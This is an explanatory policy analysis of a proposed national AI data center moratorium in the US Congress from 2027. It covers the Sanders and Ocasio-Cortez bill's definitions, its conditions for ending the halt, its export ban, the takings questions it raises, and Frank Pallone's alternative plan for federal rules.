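# Prospects for a national data center moratorium in the Democratic-led House from 2027

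## The November 2026 call for a moratorium and how a bill becomes law

A data center moratorium is a legal halt to building new data centers that lasts until a set date or until lawmakers have met certain conditions. The United States has no national moratorium. On 17 November 2026, two weeks after the Democratic Party won both chambers of Congress, Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and several other House Democrats called for one on data centers that AI companies use.

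Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill on 25 March 2026 that would pause new data centers until national safeguards are in place (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Republicans keep their House majority until the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that Congress has not passed by then dies. The 120th Congress begins the same day, and a member will have to introduce the bill again, possibly in different words. It is not yet known whether Democratic leaders would bring it to a vote, or how the dozens of newly elected Democrats would vote on it. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that a similar proposal would probably return but that it was "unclear how much steam it will gain" (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash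 sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026).

An AI data center is a site where companies use servers to train or run AI models. Builders and utilities measure its size in megawatts (MW), a unit of electric power, because the power a site can draw limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts.

A 100 MW site running at full power all year would use about 0.88 terawatt-hours. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) equates 300 terawatt-hours with the yearly use of 28 million American households, so the site would match roughly 80,000 homes. Lawmakers have started to use megawatts in their bills too. Edwards described one electricity bill that applies to data centers of 20 MW or more and another that starts at 150 MW.

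### The press conference

Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, hosted the event outside the Capitol. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), a States Newsroom report published in an Iowa newspaper, the Times Republican, gives the fullest account. It lists two sitting members, McGovern and Rep. Chellie Pingree of Maine, and two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. They appeared with advocates and asked Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

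McGovern, an original cosponsor of the House version, said that the president and the White House were "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI." Most of the complaints, though, were about local effects. WHYN, a radio station in his state, reported in *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026) that he accused "big tech oligarchs" of poisoning water, driving up energy costs and displacing jobs. Pingree cited strain on the grid, dirtier air and water, and Maine's already very high energy prices.

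These arguments are in some tension with the bill, because its halt would end once Congress had legislated on the dangers of AI, a much wider condition than cheaper power or cleaner water. A member of Congress who agrees with everything Pingree said about electricity could reasonably favor a bill about electricity instead, and several exist.

The event is worth taking seriously mainly because of the posts the two sitting members hold. McGovern is the ranking member (the minority party's senior member) of the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor. A ranking member usually becomes chair when the majority changes, and McGovern chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023. Pingree is the top Democrat on the Appropriations subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's yearly budget, and the Times Republican described her as in line to chair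 it. Hamawy and Lawrence will add two votes when they arrive in January, but newcomers normally have little influence over the agenda.

The call is not a position of the House Democratic caucus. The Times Republican introduced the four speakers as "leading and incoming" Democrats, and "leading" fits their committee posts, but none of them belongs to the party's elected leadership. In the summer, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported little support for the idea in Congress. One exception was Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, ranking member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had endorsed a national moratorium a week earlier.

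The idea also has some Republican support. In the week before the press conference, Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his fellow Republicans to act on data centers while they still had the Senate majority, and his proposals included a moratorium, Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

### The new majorities

Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, according to the Associated Press count in Commander's *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026). The 260th was Minnesota's 1st district, where Jake Johnson led by 317 votes after a recount that officials expect to certify on 8 December. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026). Democrats will therefore probably hold between 260 and 262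 of the 435 seats.

Before the election, Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026). Democrats gained nine seats. Gioino, in *Mississippi elects first Democratic senator in 44 years* (2026), noted on 11 November that a win in Alaska would bring the caucus to 56. Mary Peltola has since won there, so the new Senate will divide 56 to 44. The 56 include two independents, one of them Sanders.

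It is hard to say how far voters chose these majorities because of data centers. Edwards cited a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats. But Republicans lost heavily across the country, and Edwards's summary does not separate the effect of party from that of data centers. The local ballot measures are more direct evidence, and voters backed some form of restriction in nearly all of them.

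### Where the campaign came from

Food & Water Watch first called for a full halt in October 2025 and believes it was probably the first national organization to do so. On 8 December 2025, it sent Congress a letter with more than 230 signatory groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. In the letter, the groups asked for a national moratorium on approving and building new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted."

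Their case rested mostly on electricity and water. According to FedScoop's *Environmental groups to Congress*, they relied on a forecast that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, the centers could use as much electricity as 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. The groups also blamed the buildout for more fossil fuel pollution and higher power prices. They raised AI itself last, citing lost jobs and a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Their demand was mainly environmental, whereas the bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez later wrote makes AI legislation the condition for lifting the halt.

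Democrats responded coolly to the letter. Davidson, in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium* (2025), found that many were concerned about data centers but none had called for a complete halt. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the groups should be asking for an energy plan with room for renewables. "We're growing, so we need more energy sources," she said. Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a longtime champion of climate policy, praised the advocacy without endorsing a moratorium. Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon said he would not endorse one yet and that colleagues were still working through the idea. The day after the letter went out, two House Democrats introduced a far milder bill that would direct federal energy regulators to recommend ways to protect household electricity rates.

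Davidson also observed that the signatories were mostly from the most progressive environmental groups, and that the more center-left ones had not signed. Mitch Jones, Food & Water Watch's managing director of policy and litigation, said some members of Congress were interested but declined to name them. He hoped the campaign would at least widen the debate in Congress, since a moratorium was unlikely to become law under President Donald Trump.

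Over the following year the campaign did better than that reception suggested. It had a bill by March. A second letter, with more than 520 signatories, went to Congress in June (Food & Water Watch, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The new signers included Americans for Financial Reform, which is not an environmental group. The demand had narrowed to "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's word for the very largest. Frank Pallone endorsed a moratorium on 24 June. His office cited power bills, air and water as his reasons, and warned that data centers could account for more than 15 percent of US electricity demand by 2030 (*Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

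The campaign gained a handful of people in useful posts in 2026, but it is much less clear whether it also gained many votes. How useful the posts are depends on how Congress handles a bill.

### The steps from bill to law

Any House member can introduce a bill on any day the House is in session, and others can sign on as cosponsors. Because this takes almost no effort, a new moratorium bill in January 2027 would not by itself be much evidence that a moratorium is likely to pass. The Speaker, whom the House elects on its first day, then refers the bill to the committee or committees that cover its subject, and most bills go no further. Energy and Commerce is the main committee for energy and much of technology policy.

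The committee's chair decides what happens next. The chair may schedule a hearing, where members question witnesses. A hearing doesn't change the law, but the House can hold one without the Senate or the president, and a committee can subpoena a company that declines to come. If the chair wants the bill to move, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Sending it requires only a majority of the committee. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule. When Energy and Commerce prepared to vote on data center energy bills in July 2026, under a Republican chair, Siegel and Portuondo reported that a moratorium was not under consideration.

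A major bill that clears its committee normally goes to the Rules Committee, which writes a special rule, a resolution that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on the rule before it votes on the bill. McGovern's post would matter at this stage because a special rule can let a member offer a moratorium as an amendment to another member's bill, such as one on electricity rates, even when the House's ordinary rules would forbid it as off-topic. But the Speaker effectively chooses the majority's members of the Rules Committee, and they rarely act against the Speaker's wishes, so McGovern could probably do little for a moratorium without the leadership's support.

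On the floor, a bill needs a majority of the members voting, which is 218 if all 435 vote. The House can also suspend its rules and pass a bill quickly with a two-thirds vote, but leaders mostly keep this procedure for uncontroversial measures. If a committee is holding up a bill, 218 members can force a floor vote by signing a discharge petition. Members of the majority party seldom sign one, because it means publicly defying their own leaders.

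The bill then goes to the Senate, where the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor. Senators can debate most bills without a time limit, so opponents can block a vote by refusing to let the debate end. Ending debate takes cloture, a vote that normally needs 60 of the 100 senators, four more than the Democratic caucus will have. After cloture, a simple majority can pass the bill. If the Senate has changed the text, the House has to agree to the changes, or the two chambers have to negotiate a common version and each pass it.

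The bill finally goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Trump's administration has promoted the data center buildout and his term runs until January 2029, so supporters of a moratorium have to plan for a veto throughout the 120th Congress.

Spending bills go through the same steps, but Congress has to pass them, or a temporary substitute, every year to keep the government running. The president also cannot strike out a single clause and sign the rest. Members who could never pass a measure on its own therefore often try to attach it to a spending bill as a rider, a clause that forbids the use of the bill's money for a named purpose. In the House, spending bills start in the Appropriations subcommittees, including the one Pingree is in line to chair.

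## The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which McGovern and his colleagues asked Congress to pass, would stop nearly all construction of AI data centers in the United States as soon as it became law, including work already under way. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June, with operative sections that match the Senate bill's.

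Sanders introduced his version alone. The House version had nine original cosponsors, including McGovern, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Terri Sewell of Alabama, according to the official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By the end of August it had 14, all Democrats, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither Pingree nor Pallone was among them, despite Pallone's endorsement in June.

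By then both chambers had only referred the bill to committee. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The House sent it to Energy and Commerce and also to Foreign Affairs, which handles export controls, because one section would ban exports of computing hardware. The additional House referral is a small obstacle, since it lets a second chair delay the bill unless the Speaker sets a deadline.

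Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress, and cosponsors will have to sign on again. Sanders will very probably try. After the midterms he wrote on X that there were "no more excuses" and that Democrats must deliver, Newsweek reported. He and Ocasio-Cortez can change the text when they reintroduce it, and have good reason to, because some of it is loosely worded.

### Which sites the halt would cover

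Almost everything depends on the definition in section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Buildings and equipment together form an "artificial intelligence data center" if they meet all three of these conditions:

1. They stand on a single site, or on sites that are contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected."
2. The same entity owns or operates them, or entities under common control do.
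3. Either (a) someone uses them to develop or operate AI models "at scale," or (b) their power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and they can deliver 20 kilowatts (kW) or more to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid.

Item 3(a) covers how a site is used and 3(b) covers its equipment, and a site needs to meet only one of them. Racks, the cabinets that hold servers, mostly draw well under 20 kilowatts (kW) when filled with ordinary business servers. Two of the eight-chip AI servers that Nvidia sold in 2023 together draw about 20 kW, and its newer racks draw around 120 kW, so the 20 kW threshold separates AI hardware from ordinary servers fairly well.

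The second condition stops a company from dividing a campus among its subsidiaries to stay under 20 MW. Tenants in a shared building also count together because one landlord owns it. The phrase "otherwise connected" is vaguer. Companies can train one model across distant sites linked by fiber-optic cable, and a court might have to decide whether sites linked this way count as one.

Applied to five projects, the definition gives these results:

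| Project | Is it an AI data center under the bill? | Would the work have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| New university AI cluster, 0.5 MW | Only if its use is "at scale" | Probably not |
| New 60 MW cloud site, air-cooled, racks below 20 kW | Not by its equipment, but perhaps by its use | Depends on what customers run |
| New 60 MW cryptocurrency mine, liquid-cooled | Yes | Yes |
| Half-built AI campus | Almost certainly | Yes |
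| New chips in an existing AI hall | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "upgrading" |

The university cluster is far too small to meet the equipment test, so whether the bill covers it depends on the phrase "at scale", which the bill does not define. The phrase could refer to the number of chips, the size of the models or the number of people using them. A court would probably exclude a few hundred chips on which graduate students train research models, but the outcome is less certain for a cluster of the same size that runs a chatbot for 50,000 students. Sewell's office described the bill as a pause on "large" AI data centers in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026). That may well be what the sponsors intend, but the use test has no minimum size. A numerical threshold would resolve the ambiguity, like the one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier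 AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The conventional cloud site exceeds 20 MW but falls outside the equipment test because it has neither dense racks nor liquid cooling. However, the text refers to "a single server rack," so on a literal reading, one dense rack installed for one customer would bring in all 60 MW. The use test is also a problem here, because many AI services run partly on ordinary servers and a cloud company often doesn't know what its customers are running.

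A cryptocurrency mine that meets the bill's equipment test is an "artificial intelligence data center" even if nobody runs an AI model there, because the test doesn't mention AI. This makes some sense, since an inspector can check a site's power supply and cooling without knowing what its computers are calculating, and several mining companies have already converted sites to AI. But the bill has no exemption for mines that don't convert, or for scientific computing. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Energy Department uses for nuclear weapons research, is liquid-cooled and draws about 30 MW, so upgrading it would arguably be illegal too.

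The half-built campus is the clearest of the five cases and has by far the most money at stake. Construction may not "commence or proceed," and "proceed" can only refer to work that has already started. Courts are unlikely to accept the argument that nobody "uses" an unfinished building for AI, because the halt would then never apply to anything new. The bill exempts neither projects near completion nor work to finish a roof or make a site safe. Halls already running could keep running, because the bill restricts construction and upgrading but not operation.

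For chip replacements, everyone would agree that the hall is an AI data center, but the dispute would be over whether the work is a repair or an upgrade. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one is a repair, while replacing a whole hall of 2023 chips with 2026 chips is an upgrade in the ordinary sense and seems to be forbidden, since the definition includes "equipment." Fitting a newer chip because Nvidia no longer sells the old one falls between the two.

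The sponsors have described this part in different ways. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing data centers, which would not cover replacing chips inside the same building. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, applies the halt to the construction or upgrading of "new AI data center projects," but the bill itself, which a court would go by, covers "new or existing" centers. Whether existing centers can upgrade their chips matters a great deal for computing capacity, since each generation of chips does much more work with the same power.

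No agency would have clear authority to settle these questions, because the bill doesn't direct anyone to write regulations. The Energy Department could publish an interpretation, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Courts would probably define "at scale" through several years of lawsuits.

### What would end the halt

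Construction could resume only after Congress had enacted one or more laws that "ensure" all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics. Congress would have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs, and would have to make sure that the public shares in the wealth of AI companies.
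- Every data center built or upgraded after the halt meets five conditions. It does not raise consumers' utility bills, and it does not worsen climate change or harm the environment. The communities it affects can approve or reject it. No government subsidizes it. It creates union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Otherwise, the moratorium would continue even if Congress did everything on the list.

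Some of the conditions are close to impossible to meet if read literally. Any large building does some harm to the environment, and the bill does not limit the environmental condition to serious harm. Whether a data center has raised anyone's electricity bill depends on what the bill would have been without it, which regulators can only estimate. The jobs condition calls for a law that prevents AI from displacing workers. Such a law would be one of the largest economic measures in decades, and there is no agreement within either party on what it would contain.

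One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. The repeal would need only a single sentence, which could be part of a spending bill. The list sets out what the sponsors think Congress owes the public before building resumes, but the express termination clause is the part that would have legal effect.

Repeal would still have to go through the House, the Senate and the president. Because the halt would have no end date, 41 senators could normally keep it in force by refusing cloture. The sponsors presumably see this as an advantage, since the AI industry would need Congress to pass AI legislation and would lobby for it. But senators who wanted a permanent halt would have a reason to block that legislation.

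### Whether the pending AI bills would meet the conditions

Members of Congress have written three substantial bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), which give a rough idea of how far the list goes beyond current proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

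The MONITOR Act comes closest to the moratorium bill's condition on approval before release. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December (Targeted News Service, *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package to Place Guardrails*, 2026). Independent organizations would test an advanced model, and its developer would then need a license to release it. That is federal approval in the ordinary sense, but only for the most advanced models. The moratorium bill refers more broadly to "artificial intelligence products," which on its face includes hiring software and AI toys.

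The SAFE AI Act is stricter in most ways but might fail this condition on a technicality. Reps. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The commerce secretary could then block a release. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, a company could release any model the secretary did not block, whereas the moratorium bill would require the government to "review and approve" each product. A friendly Congress would no doubt accept a decision not to block as approval. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but that needn't prolong a moratorium, because the halt would end when Congress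 enacted the required laws, even if they did not yet apply.

The FRONTIER Act would not meet the condition. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July, with requirements for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A later revision by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on.

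In the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, none of the three proposals provides for sharing AI companies' wealth, protecting jobs or regulating data center sites. Congress could pass all three without doing most of what the moratorium bill lists. Because none of them imposes a moratorium, they also have no clause for ending one, although negotiators could easily add such a clause.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to developing them. The most obvious input is computing capacity. A regulator could slow AI development directly, company by company, without halting data center construction. For members who worry mainly about the danger from AI itself, this is a more precise tool than a construction ban, and the bill already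 has one Republican supporter.

### Reports, inspections and the missing penalty

The bill would require the energy secretary to publish a report every quarter on each AI data center in the country. The reports would cover eleven subjects, including water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, the number of permanent jobs, and any agreements with utilities or governments. Much of this information is now hard to find, and the reports could be useful even if the rest of the bill failed.

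Each report must include a certification that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidy. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, so many existing sites could not truthfully certify this, and the bill has no provision for those sites.

To gather the information and check that construction had stopped, the secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make "future permitting" depend on compliance. That last power is probably weaker than it sounds, because cities and counties issue most building permits for data centers and the Energy Department issues none. The text also does not identify whose permits the secretary could withhold.

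The bill sets no fine or criminal penalty for building in defiance of the moratorium, and it gives neighbors no right to sue. By contrast, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations of the SAFE AI Act. The Justice Department could probably still ask a federal court to order a company to stop building, and a company that ignored the order could face heavy fines for contempt. Banks and insurers would also be reluctant to back construction that a federal statute forbids.

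But all of this except the banks' caution depends on an administration that wants to enforce the law. If Congress managed to override Trump's veto, his Justice and Energy Departments would be responsible for enforcing the moratorium for the rest of his term. Environmental groups probably could not sue to enforce it themselves, because federal courts seldom let private parties enforce a statute unless Congress has given them that right. The obvious fix would be a clause allowing states and affected residents to sue.

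### The export ban

A halt that applied only in the United States would encourage companies to build elsewhere, so the sponsors included export controls in Section 4. From the day of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the moratorium's list. The ban would also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users within a country.

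The United States has no such laws, and probably no other country does either. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI products but doesn't share out AI companies' wealth or require union labor at data centers. The ban would therefore initially apply to practically the whole world, including Britain, Japan and other allies. The bill makes no exception for them and gives the secretary no power to grant one.

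*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) says the purpose of the ban is to stop a global race to build AI that eliminates jobs or destroys the planet. Foreign governments would have a strong reason to pass similar laws, since American companies design most of the best AI chips. They would also have a strong reason to buy chips from China or develop their own, which the bill does nothing to discourage.

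The export ban in section 4 also has drafting faults. *Section by Section* describes a ban on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware," but the bill refers to semiconductors and any product containing integrated circuits, and relies on the intended use to narrow the scope. An exporter would have to know whether a shipment of network switches was going to an AI data center. The bill's definition of an AI data center applies only "in this section," meaning section 3, so the term is undefined in section 4. The export ban also would not end with the moratorium, so it could still be in force after Congress allowed building to resume at home.

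### Compensation for stalled projects

A company with an unfinished campus would very likely sue. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and courts sometimes treat a regulation as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. The leading case on moratoriums is the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*.

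The agency had halted almost all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their property for that time. The court disagreed by six votes to three, reasoning that land keeps some value during a temporary halt because the owner will be able to build later. It said courts should instead apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which they weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner had invested, and the character of the government's action.

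*Tahoe-Sierra* would help the government a lot against the owner of an empty field. That owner could still build a warehouse or sell the land to a farmer, while the landowners at Lake Tahoe could build almost nothing. A developer who had lawfully begun a campus and spent several billion dollars on it would have a far better claim, partly because a half-finished hall with its own substation is not worth much for other purposes.

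The lack of an end date would also help the developer. The planning agency at Lake Tahoe had a specific task and finished it, but Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, still suggested that a moratorium of more than one year might deserve "special skepticism." A judge might not consider a halt temporary if it lasts until Congress has reorganized the economic effects of AI. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), however, even a permanent ban is automatically a taking only if it leaves the property with no economic use, and most sites would keep some.

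Most claims would probably fail, though some from half-built projects would have a fair chance. Developers would seek money, the usual remedy, in the Court of Federal Claims, but winning would not let them resume construction while the halt was in force. Exempting projects beyond a certain stage would remove the strongest claims, but it would also allow much of the building that the sponsors want to stop.

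### The sponsors' reasons and the objections

The sponsors argue mainly that AI is moving faster than Congress can follow. Sanders called Congress "way behind" in understanding the technology, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the halt as a way to give democracy "a chance to catch up." The bill's findings have the same emphasis. Nine of their ten warnings about AI come from executives and scientists, on subjects such as mass unemployment, surveillance and human extinction. Only the tenth concerns a data center, the one Meta is building in Louisiana.

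If the danger is AI itself, stopping construction is an indirect remedy. Companies could keep training and releasing models on the computers they have, and the bill would not regulate those models in the meantime. The sponsors could fairly reply that new computing capacity is one of the main drivers of AI progress and that a building site is much easier to see than a training run. The bill's findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to a slowdown, but both men said so on the condition that other countries slow down too. The bill would start with the United States alone and rely on the export ban to bring in the others.

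Ocasio-Cortez also pointed to data centers that have raised electricity bills. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a good case for a national law on this point. When a town refuses a data center, the developer can move to a neighboring town with weaker rules, and customers across the region may still pay more for power. The paper gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected many of the same people. A national halt would prevent this, but so would national rules on siting and costs, which would not require halting every project in the meantime.

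The AI Now Institute supports the bill but recommends two additions. The first is an end date for the moratorium, so that states and local governments can write their own rules before building resumes. An end date would also make the moratorium easier for the government to defend in court, but it would weaken the pressure on Congress because companies could wait for the moratorium to expire. The second is a guarantee that federal rules won't override stricter state and local ones. The current text doesn't override any state law, so this would matter mostly for the later laws that end the moratorium.

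A different objection is that no data center could earn an exemption, even if it brought its own clean power, paid all its costs, hired union workers and won a local referendum. Sen. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has proposed a moratorium for his state that, according to Newsweek, would let projects go ahead if they didn't raise bills, pollute or depend on secret deals. If Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez copied this, they would probably satisfy many people whose complaints are local. But they would give up the main point of their bill, since a clean and popular data center can still train a dangerous model.

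The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response." He said that AI companies should not pass infrastructure costs on to ordinary consumers and that developers should pay the extra costs they cause. He is probably right about electricity prices, but his remedy would do nothing about job losses or unsafe models, which take up most of the bill's findings.

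The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The warning is too broad, because existing sites could keep operating and companies could still build conventional ones. But it has some merit, because one dense rack can make a cloud site count as an AI data center under the bill's definition, so cautious companies would hold back on ordinary buildings too. The sponsors could easily fix this by covering only sites where dense or liquid-cooled racks account for some minimum share of the power.

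The objection that probably carries the most weight among lawmakers is that a moratorium would help China. Sen. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" and said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI, Daly reported in March. The sponsors' reply is the export ban, which would cut China off from American AI hardware more completely than current rules do. The ban might slow China down, but the moratorium would stop new construction in the United States completely. China makes AI chips of its own, and some chips get past export controls. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, Hashim and colleagues reported.

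## Frank Pallone's plan for federal rules and hearings

A moratorium bill that follows the usual steps will start in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the House first sent the 2026 version. The committee also writes most federal law on electricity, air pollution, drinking water and chemicals, and describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any committee in Congress that writes such laws. Its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, is therefore in a better position to act on data centers than anyone who spoke at McGovern's press conference. But his plan differs somewhat from theirs, because since July 2026 he has wanted to try federal rules first and turn to a moratorium only if Congress fails to pass them.

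### Whether Pallone will be chair

Pallone chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023 and will very probably chair it again, but House Democrats do not appear to have confirmed him by 6 December. Their Steering and Policy Committee, which the leadership largely controls, recommends a chair for each committee. The full caucus then votes by secret ballot, and the House formally approves the result in January.

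This process had barely started in early December. On 2 December, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, named the three co-chairs of the Steering and Policy Committee and said it "will begin its work" as the party organizes (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee*, 2026). Two days later he was still filling posts on his own team (Solender, *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies*, 2026).

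Seniority usually settles these contests, but not always. In December 2024 House Democrats replaced David Scott of Georgia with the much less senior Angie Craig of Minnesota as ranking member of the Agriculture Committee.

### From a halt to a threat

Pallone came to support the moratorium fairly late. In December 2025 he and Kathy Castor of Florida, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to put "holding American families harmless" first in its plans for data centers on the grid (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *E&C Democratic Leaders Demand FERC Protect Families from Skyrocketing Energy Bills*, 2025). FERC regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. In April 2026 Pallone still saw "good ideas" in the Republicans' data center bills (Portuondo, *Dems offer cautious backing for GOP data center energy push*,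 2026).

Pallone endorsed a moratorium on 24 June, at a subcommittee markup of eight bills, most of them about data centers and the grid. It would last until Congress found a way to protect the nation's air, water and power bills. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026) gives his reasons in full. He cited an estimate from the mid-Atlantic grid operator that ratepayers had paid more than $9 billion in the previous year for the electricity data centers need, and said that electricity prices nationally were 18 percent higher than when Trump took office. The $9 billion estimate is much better evidence for his case, because fuel costs and grid repairs also raise electricity prices.

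Local politics seem to have mattered at least as much as these figures. Pallone named four towns in his New Jersey district that had sought moratoriums and a city, New Brunswick, that had stopped a project. Castor said Pallone had told her that local governments were sending him resolutions against data centers "all the time."

By 20 July he was more tentative, telling the full committee that "we may need a moratorium" if Congress did not put sufficient limits in place (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup*, 2026). He told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he now planned to pursue "federal guardrails" first as chair, and that if he couldn't get them, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real." He contrasted his approach with that of New York, where Gov. Kathy Hochul had paused new permits while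 her administration worked on its policies, but added, "We're kind of both saying the same thing."

Whether the halt or the rules come first matters more than he allowed. Companies have a strong reason to help write the rules if a halt comes first, because they can't build until the rules exist. If Congress starts with the rules, companies can keep building while it argues, so they benefit from delay. Sites they finish in the meantime may also escape the new requirements, since laws of this kind often exempt existing buildings. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, recommends pausing first, and its representative told Heatmap that technology companies were otherwise "writing their own rules."

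Pallone's latest statement appears to be from 3 September, when he said that a moratorium "should be put in place" if Congress failed to adopt strong guidelines. This is firmer than "may need" but has the same condition (the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Republicans for Weak Response to Data Centers Crisis*, 2026). He does not seem to have said anything new about a moratorium since the election, and the Times Republican did not name him among the speakers on 17 November.

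Unlike Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, Pallone has also never made AI legislation a condition for resuming construction. A moratorium he wrote would probably last until Congress had dealt with pollution and electricity bills, a far easier condition to meet than theirs. This difference may be one reason he had not cosponsored their bill by the end of August.

### The rules he has in mind

Pallone told Siegel he would seek pollution rules, siting standards and ratepayer protections. He has not published a bill. "We're trying to get information before we move ahead with any specific legislation," he said. His complaints are therefore the best guide to what a bill would contain.

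Most of the air pollution at a data center comes from generators, either diesel engines for emergencies or gas turbines that power the site every day. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a "major" source of pollution. The usual threshold is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant where the air meets federal standards, and 100 tons or less where it doesn't. States issue most of these permits, with oversight from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company can often stay below the threshold by agreeing to run its generators for fewer hours, and then it usually needs only a simpler state permit.

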